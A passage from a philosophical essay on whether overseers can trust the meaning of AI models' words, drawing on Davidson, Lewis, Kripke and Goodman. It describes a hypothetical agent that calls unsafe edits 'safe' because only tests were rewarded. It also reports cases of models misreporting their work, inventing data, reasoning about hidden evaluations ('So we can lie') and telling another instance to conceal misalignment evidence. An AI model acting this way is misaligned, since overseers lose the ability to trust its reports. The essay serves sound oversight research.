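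However, Stone and Stojnić mainly attack the other premise. They think that models may well lack communicative intentions, because training rewards particular texts and needn't favour any particular claim. But they deny that the meaning of people's words depends on such intentions. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae and says "rats" by mistake. "Rats" still means rats, so her sentence is false rather than meaningless, and she would lose the point in a quiz. On their view, a word has its ordinary meaning if the process that produced it, in a person or a model, selected an item with the right causal history.

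That view also explains Sita, who chose the word for the animal. The slip of the tongue is harder for Hattiangadi and Schoubye to explain, because a thought about cats leads to a sentence about rats. They could say that the conventions of English determine the meaning when a speaker says the wrong word by mistake, but then conventions can give a sentence a meaning that no one intended.

Another reply appeals to the intentions of the model's designers. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues, against Koch, that a model processes word sequences and doesn't take over anyone's reference. It holds that the model's words still refer, because its designers built it to produce true sentences. Similarly, a thermostat's display can be true because its designers built it to show the correct temperature. This argument works better for a model's answers than for its chain of thought. For example, the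 company that trained the coding agent only to pass tests had no particular purpose for the word "safe" in the agent's reasoning.

So the argument from missing intentions doesn't show that a model's words are meaningless. But Stone and Stojnić call meaning of this sort "a low bar". They give the example of the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who in 2025 asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word," and quoted lines that she hadn't written. It had not retrieved the essays. Its claim to be reading them had its ordinary meaning, which is why we can call it false, but anyone who took it as a report of what ChatGPT was doing was misled.

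### How inherited reference can move

Training text can't be the only thing that fixes what a model's words refer to, because models also name new things. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raise this problem in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). The coding agent's labels "Alpha", "Beta" and "Gamma" are an example, because nobody had previously used "Alpha" for its edit to the login page. Old words can also come to refer to new things without anyone noticing.

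Gareth Evans used the case of "Madagascar" against Kripke in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973). The name, or an earlier form of it, once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood it, and Europeans came to use it for the island without anyone deciding to rename anything. If the original naming and an intention to follow earlier speakers were enough to fix reference, "Madagascar" would still refer to the mainland. *Madagascar revisited (2014)* dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century, long after Polo's death, so his mistake alone doesn't seem to have changed what the name referred to.

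Evans concluded that a name refers to the dominant source of the information its users associate with it. Kripke gave a more social explanation. We use names mainly to communicate with the people around us, so a present intention to refer to the island can override the distant link to the mainland.

These explanations lead to different conclusions about the coding agent. Cappelen and Dever's principle resembles Evans's, and it applies to further training too. If that training connects "safe" with passing tests over many thousands of attempts, passing tests could become the dominant source of what the agent has stored under the word, though we can't tell from the principle when that would happen. On the social explanation, one agent with an odd use of "safe" is just making mistakes in English, as Polo was. That would be less clear if many copies of the agent mostly wrote for one another, because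 they might then form their own speech community.

Stone and Stojnić would describe such a change differently. They count the aardvark's name, "Napoleon", as a new word with an old spelling, and they treat apparent changes of meaning the same way. On their view, "safe" would keep its meaning, and the agent might have acquired another word with the same spelling. This wouldn't help an overseer, who sees only the spelling.

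### Truthfulness and trust

Lewis, who later answered Putnam by appealing to natural properties, gave an account in "Languages and Language" (1975) of what keeps a community's use of a word steady. He treated a language as a rule that gives each sentence its truth conditions. There are infinitely many such rules, and a population uses one of them, L, when it has a convention of *truthfulness and trust* in L. Its members try not to utter a sentence of L unless they believe it is true in L, and they tend to believe what others utter.

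For Lewis, a shared habit is a convention only if people keep to it because they expect others to. Everyone must also prefer that the others conform, some alternative must have been available that would have worked about as well, and all of this must be common knowledge. For example, engineers call harmless edits "safe" because they want to be understood and expect colleagues to take the word to mean harmless.

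Suppose another language differs from English only in that "the change is safe" is true if and only if the tests pass. The overseer reads the agent's sentences as English and trusts them. After its further training, the agent is reliable in the other language, where it writes the sentence only when it is true. Both behave with perfect regularity, but they share no convention. The training also gave the agent no reason of the kind Lewis describes to return to English, because its reward depended on the tests, and a reader's beliefs don't affect their results.

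Lewis's definition requires beliefs and preferences, which a model may not have in the full sense. Stone and Stojnić think that a model needn't take part in our conventions as long as it acts in accord with them, much as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules. But a chess program's programmers make sure that its moves are all legal, and nothing comparable ensures that an agent rewarded only for passing tests keeps using "safe" as English speakers do.

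### Does a model trained for results still defer?

Externalists can mean two things when they say that a speaker defers to her community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the term *weak deference* for a principle they attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen: a speaker's word has its conventional meaning if she acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it with that meaning. Under this principle, later training can't deprive a model's word of its conventional meaning, because it can't change where the model got the word.

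Burge's patient defers in a more demanding way, by accepting the doctor's correction and using "arthritis" differently from then on. The coding agent used to defer in this way too, since it would withdraw the word "safe" if a security specialist pointed out a danger. After further training, it keeps the word as long as the tests pass, so it no longer defers in this way, although the word has the same origin as before.

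Whether real models lose this kind of deference will depend on the tasks they train on. Training for results should preserve it if following a specialist's corrections helps a model reach the right result, but when the corrections don't affect the result, the reward does nothing to maintain deference.

Agreeing with a correction isn't enough to show deference. When Guinzburg caught ChatGPT out, it apologised and promised a "full, honest response", but that response implied that it had read some of the other pieces, which it hadn't read either. Stone and Stojnić also report research in which chatbots frequently gave up correct answers when users challenged them. Burge's patient deferred to the doctor because doctors know what counts as arthritis, and he wouldn't have given way to just anyone. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton draws a related distinction between responding to the norms of a language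 and owning them, which means treating what one says as a commitment that others can hold one to. On Leighton's view, language models respond to these norms but don't own them.

### A dilemma for the overseer

The agent now writes "the change is safe" about the edit that copies card numbers into a public log. The theories disagree about what it has written:

| | Public meaning holds whatever the agent does | Meaning follows the agent's use |
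|---|---|---|
| What the sentence means | the change will do no harm | the tests pass |
| Is it true of this edit? | no | yes |
| Does the overseer read it correctly? | yes | no |
| Is she right to expect that the agent looked for hazards? | no | no |

If the agent's words keep their public meaning, the overseer fully understands the sentence but learns little from it about the agent. If their meaning depends instead on how the agent uses them, the sentence does tell her something about the agent, but she misunderstands it. Requiring the agent to write English can at best guarantee the first case, and her expectation is just as wrong in that case as in the second.

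Where a word came from and what it tells us about its user can vary independently. In the Twin Earth case, the two men's words for water refer to different liquids, but in 1750 a visitor who read one man's "water" in the other man's sense would have predicted his behaviour equally well. The agent's word has the same origin before and after its further training, but predictions that worked before the training fail afterwards.

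Hattiangadi and Schoubye give an argument that leads to the same point. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken a language with English grammar but quite different meanings, and their text had the same statistical patterns. The model would have ended up with the same internal numbers and the same outputs. They use this against Lederman and Mahowald's suggestion that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. An externalist can accept that the model would be the same in both cases, since the two men on Earth and Twin Earth are also alike inside, though their words refer to different things. But if reference can vary while everything inside the model stays the same, knowing what a word refers to doesn't tell an overseer which internal state produced it.

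Public meaning is usually a better guide with people than this, partly because people defer to others. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, but anyone who wants to predict his exam answers has to know that he credits Peano with Gödel's theorem. Once his teacher corrects him, he stops doing so and uses the name more like everyone else does. An overseer can similarly rely on the public meaning of "safe" if corrections change when the agent writes the word and which edits it submits.

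## Can a reader rely on the principle of charity?

An overseer can learn a lot by correcting an agent and watching what it does next, but often she has only a finished transcript. When something in it looks wrong, she has to decide whether the model is mistaken about the world or is using a word in an unfamiliar way. People face this choice with one another all the time, and they usually pick the reading that makes the speaker more sensible. Donald Davidson argued that nobody could understand anybody without this habit, which is known as the principle of charity. If he was right, an overseer might seem entitled to read a model's words in whichever sense makes its reasoning sound.

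### Solving for belief and meaning together

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson gave Quine's linguist a different task. Instead of pairing foreign sentences with English ones, she states the circumstances in which each foreign sentence is true. If a man called Kurt says "Es regnet", her theory should imply something like this:

"Es regnet" is true when x says it at time t if and only if it is raining near x at t.

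A language has no longest sentence, so she can't list these results one by one. She has to derive them from a limited set of rules about words and how they combine.

Her evidence is which sentences people hold true, and when. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out her reasoning with Quine's rabbit:

1. This man holds "Gavagai" true at noon on Saturday, and a rabbit is visible to him then.
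2. After many such observations, she concludes that speakers of his language hold "Gavagai" true when, and only when, a rabbit is visible to them.
3. So when one of them says "Gavagai", it is true if and only if a rabbit is visible to the speaker.

To get from what people accept (step 2) to what is true (step 3), she has to assume that these people are usually right about rabbits in plain view.

A reader needs some assumption like charity, because whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends both on what it means and on what he believes. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, called this attitude "the vector of two forces". The reader's position is like knowing only that two numbers add up to ten, when she can't work out either number without the other. Charity lets her fill in one of the unknowns. She assumes that the speaker believes roughly what she would believe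 in his position, and then works out what his sentences mean.

The principle of charity has two parts. *Coherence* requires an interpreter to find the speaker's sentences mostly consistent with one another and with logic. *Correspondence* requires her to find the speaker mostly right about his surroundings. This second requirement is strictest for sentences about things in plain view and allows more error elsewhere.

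In Davidson's everyday example, a friend sees a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands.) The friend may have misjudged the boat. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely saw the boat correctly and uses "yawl" differently from us.

### Could a speaker be wrong about nearly everything?

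Davidson used this account to attack the idea that some people might think in terms so different from ours that we could never translate them. The same reasoning counts against the idea that a speaker might be wrong about almost everything. To attribute a false belief to someone, we must know what the belief is about. We know that only because we have interpreted many of his other sentences by finding circumstances in which, as far as we can tell, they are true. We can therefore identify his errors only if we agree with him about much else. If an interpretation makes him wrong about most things, we lose our evidence that he is talking about those things.

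Davidson argued that we don't understand what it is for sentences to be true apart from our ability to translate them into a language we know. He was answering the objection that a speaker's beliefs could be largely true but untranslatable.

Even if we accept this argument, it gives an overseer little assurance, because it concerns only most of what a speaker believes. Suppose a transcript contains 1,000 sentences, and ten of them use the word "safe". An overseer who misinterprets "safe" and interprets everything else correctly would still find agreement in 99% of the sentences, but their decisions may depend on the other ten.

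The argument also applies only to speakers. Davidson argues that if we can't find enough consistency in someone's behaviour, we should conclude that there is nothing to interpret, not that the person has bizarre beliefs. An AI agent that failed this test wouldn't count as massively mistaken, but it could still do harm, such as deleting a database.

### What should a charitable reader aim for?

The philosopher N. L. Wilson introduced the phrase "principle of charity" in 1959 for a rule about names. Suppose most of what a man called Charles says about "Caesar" is true of Julius Caesar, but he also says that Caesar was married to Boadicea, which is true only of Prasutagus. Under Wilson's rule, the name refers to whoever makes the largest number of Charles's statements true, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage. *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (Jackman,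 2003) defends a version of this rule and distinguishes it from Quine's and Davidson's principles.

Interpreting people so that more of what they say is true can give silly results. In "Reference, Meaning and Belief" (1973), Richard Grandy imagined Paul, who arrives at a party and remarks that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of Paul isn't a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only man with a martini is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him, and he is a philosopher. If we take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden, his remark is true, but only by a coincidence he knows nothing about. Grandy preferred to interpret Paul as making a mistake that we can explain. He called his rule the *principle of humanity*. MDWiki's *Principle of humanity* quotes Daniel Dennett's formulation, that we should give a speaker the attitudes "one supposes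 one would have oneself in those circumstances".

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, made a similar allowance more exact. He imagined interpreting a man called Karl, whose experience may differ from ours. Charity then requires that a single method M of learning from evidence could have produced both his beliefs and ours:

M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs

M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

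If Karl's evidence is misleading, we should expect him to have false beliefs. Lewis added a similar condition for desires, that they should follow from Karl's beliefs and the basic values he shares with us. Lewis made both conditions approximate because training can also change a person's values and how they form beliefs from evidence.

Timothy Williamson objected to choosing interpretations that maximise truth. Under Davidson's principle, an interpretation on which Stone Age people assent to truths of quantum mechanics would count as good if it happened to fit the structure of their language. Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, proposed that reference maximises knowledge rather than truth. In an example of his that *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge* (2025) takes up, Emanuel sees a stranger, Celia, some distance away and confidently infers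 her character and life history from her face. His conclusions are wrong about Celia, but they all happen to be true of Elsie, whom he has never met. His "she" still refers to Celia, because he can know things about Celia, such as where she is standing, and he knows nothing about Elsie.

### What may the interpreter look at?

Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, whereas Lewis's has every physical fact about the speaker, Karl, including what happens inside him, what caused it and what would have happened had things been different. Lewis's interpreter must work out from these facts what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Charity is one of six principles that constrain the answer. Another requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for everything he does, not just for what he says. Lewis suspected that Davidson's problem, which starts from the sentences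 Karl holds true, might have many solutions even if his own, larger problem had only one.

Nobody could collect all the physical facts about a person, so Lewis wasn't describing a practical method. But Chalmers points out that something like it is a real task for AI systems, because developers have nearly complete access to a neural network's structure, its internal numbers and what it would do with a different input. He calls working out a system's goals and beliefs from such facts *computational interpretation*. Ideally, it would produce a "thought log", a running list of the system's goals and how likely it takes various things to be.

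Chalmers describes two kinds of principle for deciding what an internal state represents. Under *information* principles, this depends on what causes the state. For example, a state that is active when cats are present, and usually not otherwise, may represent cats. Under *use* principles, it depends on what the state causes. Chalmers thinks neither kind is likely to give a complete theory alone. Researchers who trained a network to play the board game Othello combined the two. They trained a classifier to tell from the network's activity whether a square held a black or a white tile. They then altered that activity to match a different board, and the network chose moves that suited that board.

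Even when we know the facts about a system's inside, we still have some choices in how to interpret it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compared Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is stored in register 17. If one calculator is defective and the state lacks its usual effects, the state still means the same thing, because we interpret each calculator as one of its kind. Lewis admitted that it can be unclear which kind to use. A language model might count as one of its developer's models, as one of all the models trained on English text, or as a kind of its own. Someone relying on the defective calculator also needs to know what the state does in that machine, whatever it means in the others.

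### Who is "Redwood"?

METR found that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to other organisations, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI quote this finding in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) and add that the model "may or may not be mistaken", because it seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

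So there are two ways to read a sentence like "Redwood is testing me". On the *false-belief reading*, "Redwood" refers to Redwood Research, and the model is wrong about who is testing it. On the *wide-word reading*, "Redwood" covers safety evaluators in general, and the model is right. This is the ketch and the yawl again, but the two readings lead us to expect different things:

| What the tester does | False-belief reading | Wide-word reading |
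|---|---|---|
| States credibly in the prompt that METR is running the test | the model stops calling the tester "Redwood" | it may go on doing so |
| Describes two testers, METR and Apollo Research | it calls at most one of them "Redwood" | it may call both "Redwood" |
| Asks what else the tester has published | it describes Redwood Research's work | it describes work by various evaluators |

The choice of reading doesn't matter to an overseer who wants to know only whether the model thinks someone is testing it, because on both readings it does. The choice does matter if the model writes "Redwood won't see this log." On the false-belief reading, the model may still expect some other evaluator to see the log, while on the wide-word reading it expects no safety evaluator to see it. If the model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, the second expectation is much more dangerous.

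If charity favours the reading that makes the most sentences true, the result depends on which sentences we count. Suppose we collect 100 sentences containing "Redwood". In 60 of them, the model calls some other organisation's test a Redwood test, and the other 40 are correct answers to factual questions about Redwood Research. The false-belief reading makes 40 sentences true, and the wide-word reading makes 60 true. But if we let the word have one sense in tests and another in factual answers, all 100 are true. A reader who may add a sense whenever a sentence looks false can make every sentence in any text true. Davidson and Lewis both limited this by asking for simplicity as well, though neither said how many more sentences must come out true to justify an extra sense.

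The principle of humanity gives a different answer if METR's observation is all we have. If nothing in the prompt identifies the tester, a person who had read a lot about Redwood's work might well guess wrong, as Paul did about the martini. The friend in the yawl example could see the boat clearly, but the model has no comparable view of who is testing it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's other observations make it less likely that the model simply guessed wrong about who was testing it. Across five tests for deceptive behaviour, the word "Redwood" appeared more often than even "OpenAI", and most of its varied uses had something to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. A model that was merely wrong about the tester would have no reason to use the name so widely. On Williamson's view, it would also matter that the model can tell from the task that it is in a safety test but may have no way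 of knowing whose. The wide-word reading therefore credits it with knowledge, while the false-belief reading credits it with a bad guess. But the model also knows about the real Redwood Research from its training text, which is a reason to keep the word's ordinary sense for factual answers.

The wide-word reading is more likely, but the evidence for it is far from conclusive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya mostly studied o3, an older OpenAI model, and they don't say whether their counts come from o3 or GPT-5. Some of the oddest uses seem to occur when the model is recalling "similar tasks" that it may have made up. If it falsely remembers those tasks as Redwood's, it has many false beliefs about one organisation rather than a new sense of the word. Or "Redwood" may come up because the name and safety tests occur together in the model's training text, without having any settled role in its reasoning.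 A reader who relies on charity would miss this last possibility, because they would look for the word's most sensible role and assume that it has one.

The experiments in the table would help to decide, and so would evidence from inside the model. Researchers could find the internal state that accompanies the word and check whether it is also active when the model reads about other evaluators. They could then suppress the state and see whether the model still acts as if someone were testing it. Chalmers discusses a similar case in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where researchers found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model talked obsessively about that bridge. But other bridges could activate the feature too, so a feature labelled with a proper name may also have a wider use than its label suggests.

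### Does a trained model meet charity's conditions?

Davidson's method works well for rabbits because the linguist and the speaker see the same rabbit, and she can assume it matters to them both in roughly the same way. An overseer can read a model's prompt, but she hasn't been through its training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 increasingly reasoned about graders and oversight outside the scenario in the prompt, which they call *metagaming*. In one test, the model had to fill in a private survey and then give a copy to an "AI Safety Review Board". Its reasoning included the possibility that a hidden evaluation would compare the two sets of answers. A reader who assumes the model is reasoning about the board will misread some of what it writes.

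Lewis's version of charity can allow for this, since it attributes to the speaker the beliefs we would have had given the same evidence and training. To apply it, the overseer has to know what the training rewarded. She can then ask what someone would come to mean by "safe" after thousands of attempts in which only the test results counted. But this requires information well beyond the transcript. Lewis's principle also holds only to the extent that the speaker learns from evidence as we do and shares our aims, and training may have changed both in the model.

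Charity also assumes that a speaker's beliefs are largely consistent. Chalmers thinks any system with beliefs and desires must tend to do what it believes will bring about what it wants, but he warns that other principles of human psychology may not carry over to AI. For example, researchers have edited language models to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. An edited model will advise someone who wants to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it won't name the Eiffel Tower when completing a sentence that begins "Rome has a tower called". We would expect a person who believed the tower was in Rome to do both. Reasoning models can also be inconsistent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that some of o3's reasoning made it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training, because models may switch between stated beliefs or use "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably.

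The remaining condition is sincerity. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, so she has to tell when he means what he says. Lewis let her assume that he does unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy. Models sometimes have such a reason. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the model had to report a refrigerator's temperature, and it invented a "backup refrigerator" and a temperature for it. In other cases it constructed justifications for covert actions while identifying them as deceptive elsewhere in its reasoning. METR (2026), evaluating the later model GPT-5.6 Sol, noted that OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to tell another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

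A chain of thought may be more candid than an answer. In the survey test, o3 wrote "So we can lie" in its reasoning. But a model that is candid in some passages may still leave out something relevant. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, the share of samples with metagaming fell from 54.9% late in one stage of training to 2.7% in the deployed model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write such reasoning down, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell which. An overseer would most like the first, charitable explanation to be true, so she has particular reason to want evidence for it.

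### How charity can hide a shift

Davidson's interpreter would have a fair chance of noticing a word whose meaning has shifted, because when a sentence looks false, she considers reinterpreting it, as we do with "yawl". But someone reading a model's English sees familiar words and takes their meanings for granted, so she can be charitable only by adjusting her assumptions about the facts.

The coding agent described earlier writes "the change is safe" about an edit that copies card numbers into a public log. The overseer could explain this in three ways. The agent may have overlooked the card numbers, it may now write "safe" whenever the tests pass, or the edit may be harmless because the numbers are dummy data or another program masks them before anyone sees the log. The third explanation lets her keep both the ordinary meaning of "safe" and her good opinion of the agent, and it is the only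 one that leads her to approve the edit.

Each such guess can be reasonable alone. Code often contains dummy data, and an agent that has read the whole program may know things its overseer doesn't. But she can go wrong if she makes a different excuse for each edit and never compares them. Ten edits might be "safe" only if ten unrelated facts are true, while a single change in how the agent uses the word would explain all ten. She could catch this by writing down what she had to assume each time and checking some of it. If the data turn out to be real, she has learned something about how the agent uses "safe" as well as about the edit. A language model that monitors another model may need to do the same, since it also learned to read from human text.

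Requiring the model to keep to ordinary vocabulary doesn't help here. Davidson imagined being a "Minister of Scientific Language" who orders people to talk about states of the body instead of emotions and thoughts. Even if everyone obeyed, he couldn't tell whether their way of thinking had changed, because they might use the new phrases to mean what they meant by the old ones. He concluded that we can't judge that people's concepts are the same just because they keep an old vocabulary.

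### How much charity is unavoidable?

On Davidson's view, an overseer has to give the model some benefit of the doubt, because "Charity is forced on us". To suspect that "Redwood" has an unusual sense, we have to read "is", "testing" and "me" in their usual senses. If we doubted every word at once, no sentence could count as evidence about any of them. Davidson argued that in translation generally, we can make sense of a failure when it is local, because we can see what has gone wrong from the successful translation around it.

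Davidson was defending charity towards a speaker's sentences as a whole. It doesn't follow that we should be charitable about any particular word. In his own yawl example, we give up the usual interpretation of one word and keep the rest. An overseer can do the same with the few words her decisions depend on. She can read "file", "line" and "because" as usual, and still ask for evidence that the agent writes "safe" only when it has looked for hazards.

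Davidson also thought that when others think differently from us, no general principle or evidence can force us to decide that the difference lies in their beliefs rather than their concepts. However, the two readings of "Redwood" predict different behaviour, so evidence can at least favour one of them.

The evidence an overseer gathers about what a model's words mean holds only for a limited time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Davidson, in his more careful statements, said we interpret one individual's speech over a given stretch of time, not a whole community's language. So whenever a developer trains the model further, the overseer has to check the important words again.

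## If a model has used a word as we do so far, will it go on doing so?

An overseer who rechecks "safe" after each round of training learns how the agent uses the word for the edits in her test, but she then relies on the word for edits that nobody has examined. Even if the agent never changes again, her test doesn't settle what the agent will write about those edits. Saul Kripke and Nelson Goodman each devised a puzzle that shows how much such a test leaves open.

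### Quus and grue

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagined someone working out 57 + 68 for the first time. Anyone has done only finitely many sums, and for the sake of the example all of hers have involved numbers smaller than 57. She answers 125. A sceptic objects that, going by her past use of "plus", she should have answered 5, because what she has always meant by the word is *quus*:

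x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both rules. She might reply that she learned a general method, such as pushing two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. But she has only counted small heaps, so the sceptic can raise the same doubt about "count". He accepts that 57 + 68 is 125, but asks which fact about her made "plus" mean addition. Kripke argued that nobody can find one.

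Goodman's puzzle about prediction, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), uses an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if someone observes it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead us to expect different colours from emeralds first observed after the date. We can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman thought we favour "green" because people have long used it in predictions. This is a habit of ours, and a learner with a different history might not share it.

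The number of rules that fit a model's past use of a word doubles with each kind of situation we haven't checked. Suppose there are 30 kinds of situation and we have checked ten. The word could apply or not apply to each of the other 20, so 2²⁰ rules, more than a million, fit what we have seen.

### What the puzzles mean for an overseer

When we reshuffled what the agent's words refer to, every sentence kept its truth conditions, so the overseer's expectations stayed as good as before. But she would notice the difference between plus and quus, because "57 + 68 = 125" is true if "+" means plus and false if it means quus.

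Suppose she audits 300 of the agent's edits, all shorter than 500 lines, and finds that it wrote "safe" exactly when a careful engineer would have. If the next edits come from the same mix, she can be fairly confident that it will keep doing so. An agent that misused the word for 1% of such edits would get through 300 of them without an error only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But her audit fits two rules equally well. The agent might write "safe" when an edit is harmless, or it might do that only for short edits and write "safe" for longer ones whenever the tests pass. The 1% figure doesn't apply to 2,000-line edits, which she also has the least time to read herself.

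Philosophers have tried to answer Kripke by appealing to dispositions. On this view, the woman meant addition because she was already disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to take in. He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes, which this view would count as correct answers to some other question. Neither objection matters much to an overseer, because she wants to know what the agent will write, not what it ought to write. A trained network's internal numbers already determine how likely it is to write "safe" about any edit she could show it. So there is a fact about how the agent will use the word, but she can test it on only one edit at a time.

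Kripke's own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, was to look to the community. We say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. This describes well how people keep one another in line, but it depends on somebody checking, and the overseer relies on the agent's word where nobody will. (Lewis's preference for natural properties counts against quus as an interpretation, but it can't show which rule a particular network has learned.)

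In everyday life, we still trust a colleague who has got a few dozen sums right. We expect her to continue as we would, because people nearly always do. We need experiments to find out whether language models do too.

### Models that define a word and then misapply it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a short exam works for people. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each possible example as valid or invalid. People hold only a small set of interpretations. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, but nobody follows the right pattern for fifty-seven haikus and then switches to another. A few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a *keystone*, can therefore rule out every mistaken interpretation a person might have.

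If models can have interpretations that no person has, a model may pass the keystone and still misapply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of the legend. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to use the concept:

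| Task | Score in the study | Wrong answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55, where 1 is guessing | about 28 |
| Produce an example that meets given constraints | 0.40 | 40 |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40 |

When the exam required some correct classifications as well as a definition, it was only slightly better at predicting how a model would do on further examples.

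These models seem to use the words badly rather than mean something else by them. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, recognised that it didn't. If the model had a different meaning for "rhyme", it would have accepted its own line. In a systematic test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and was asked in a separate query which of the two it was. GPT-4o scored 0.64 for incoherence, on a scale where 1 is guessing, so it contradicted itself about a third of the time. A model with a settled meaning of its own would have given consistent answers.

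DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 for incoherence but still misclassified nearly a quarter of the examples that the researchers gave it. A stable interpretation that differs from ours would explain this, but it would be explained equally well if the model writes easy examples for itself and then misclassifies harder ones from economics students and poetry competitions. Mancoridis and colleagues argued from particular cases that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, which is weaker evidence than giving people the same tasks. The models are well behind today's, so the error rates are probably out of date, but the point about exams doesn't depend on them. If the overseer asks the agent what it means by "safe", she can't tell from a good definition which edits it will apply the word to.

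### How likely is "likely"?

Probability words make it easier to compare people and models, because we can ask both to put a number on each word. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared models' numbers for 17 expressions with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of them and GPT-3.5 on 11. GPT-4's median matched the human one for "almost certain" and "about even" but was 15 percentage points away for "likely". A later summary for general readers, *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance when a reader takes it to mean about 65%.

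Newer models come closer to people's use of probability words, but differences remain. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, up to GPT-5.5, what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated most of the others somewhat higher than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%, though people disagree among themselves about that word.

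They then tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and in a fresh query asked what number that word stood for. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5, and the small model Mistral-7B was off by 27, a result they couldn't distinguish from chance.

GPT-5.5's results come closer than anything in the potemkin experiments to showing that a model means something different by a word. A model that uses these words consistently, but gives some of them higher probabilities than we do, isn't confused. A reader who knew the offset could correct for it, as she might with a colleague who says "possible" to mean fifty-fifty. She couldn't do this with Mistral-7B, because its use isn't consistent. Some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and people may come from the human averages, which predate current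 models by decades and may no longer describe how people use the words.

Asking a model what number a word stands for is still a way of asking for a definition. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, looked instead at how often a model is right when it uses the word. They had GPT-4o answer science questions and express its confidence in words. They then fitted a value to each phrase so that the values predicted, as well as possible, which answers were correct:

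| Phrase | Fitted value for GPT-4o | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| confident | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The values in the lower rows are much less certain than they look. "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all have exactly the same value, 0.355, which suggests that the fit had few examples of each. The table therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4o is always wrong when it writes "likely".

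Even if the values were exact, they wouldn't show that "very likely" means something different to GPT-4o. A weather forecaster who calls rain "very likely" and is wrong two times in three is overconfident, and we don't suppose she means "probably not". To tell overconfidence from a different meaning, we could let the model look up the answer for a small fee. If it writes "very likely" and skips the lookup, it is acting as though it were sure, and its mistake is about science. If it pays whenever it writes "very likely", as a system with only a 36% chance of being right should, then the phrase means something else. Only in the second case would a reader misjudge the model's confidence, and so lose semantic access.

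Some evidence also suggests that models read words like "likely" differently depending on the sentence. Petridis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement they took to be true. People do this too, but much less. A number obtained for "likely" on its own may therefore be wrong when the word appears in a sentence about an untested subject.

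### Asking for a "lack answer"

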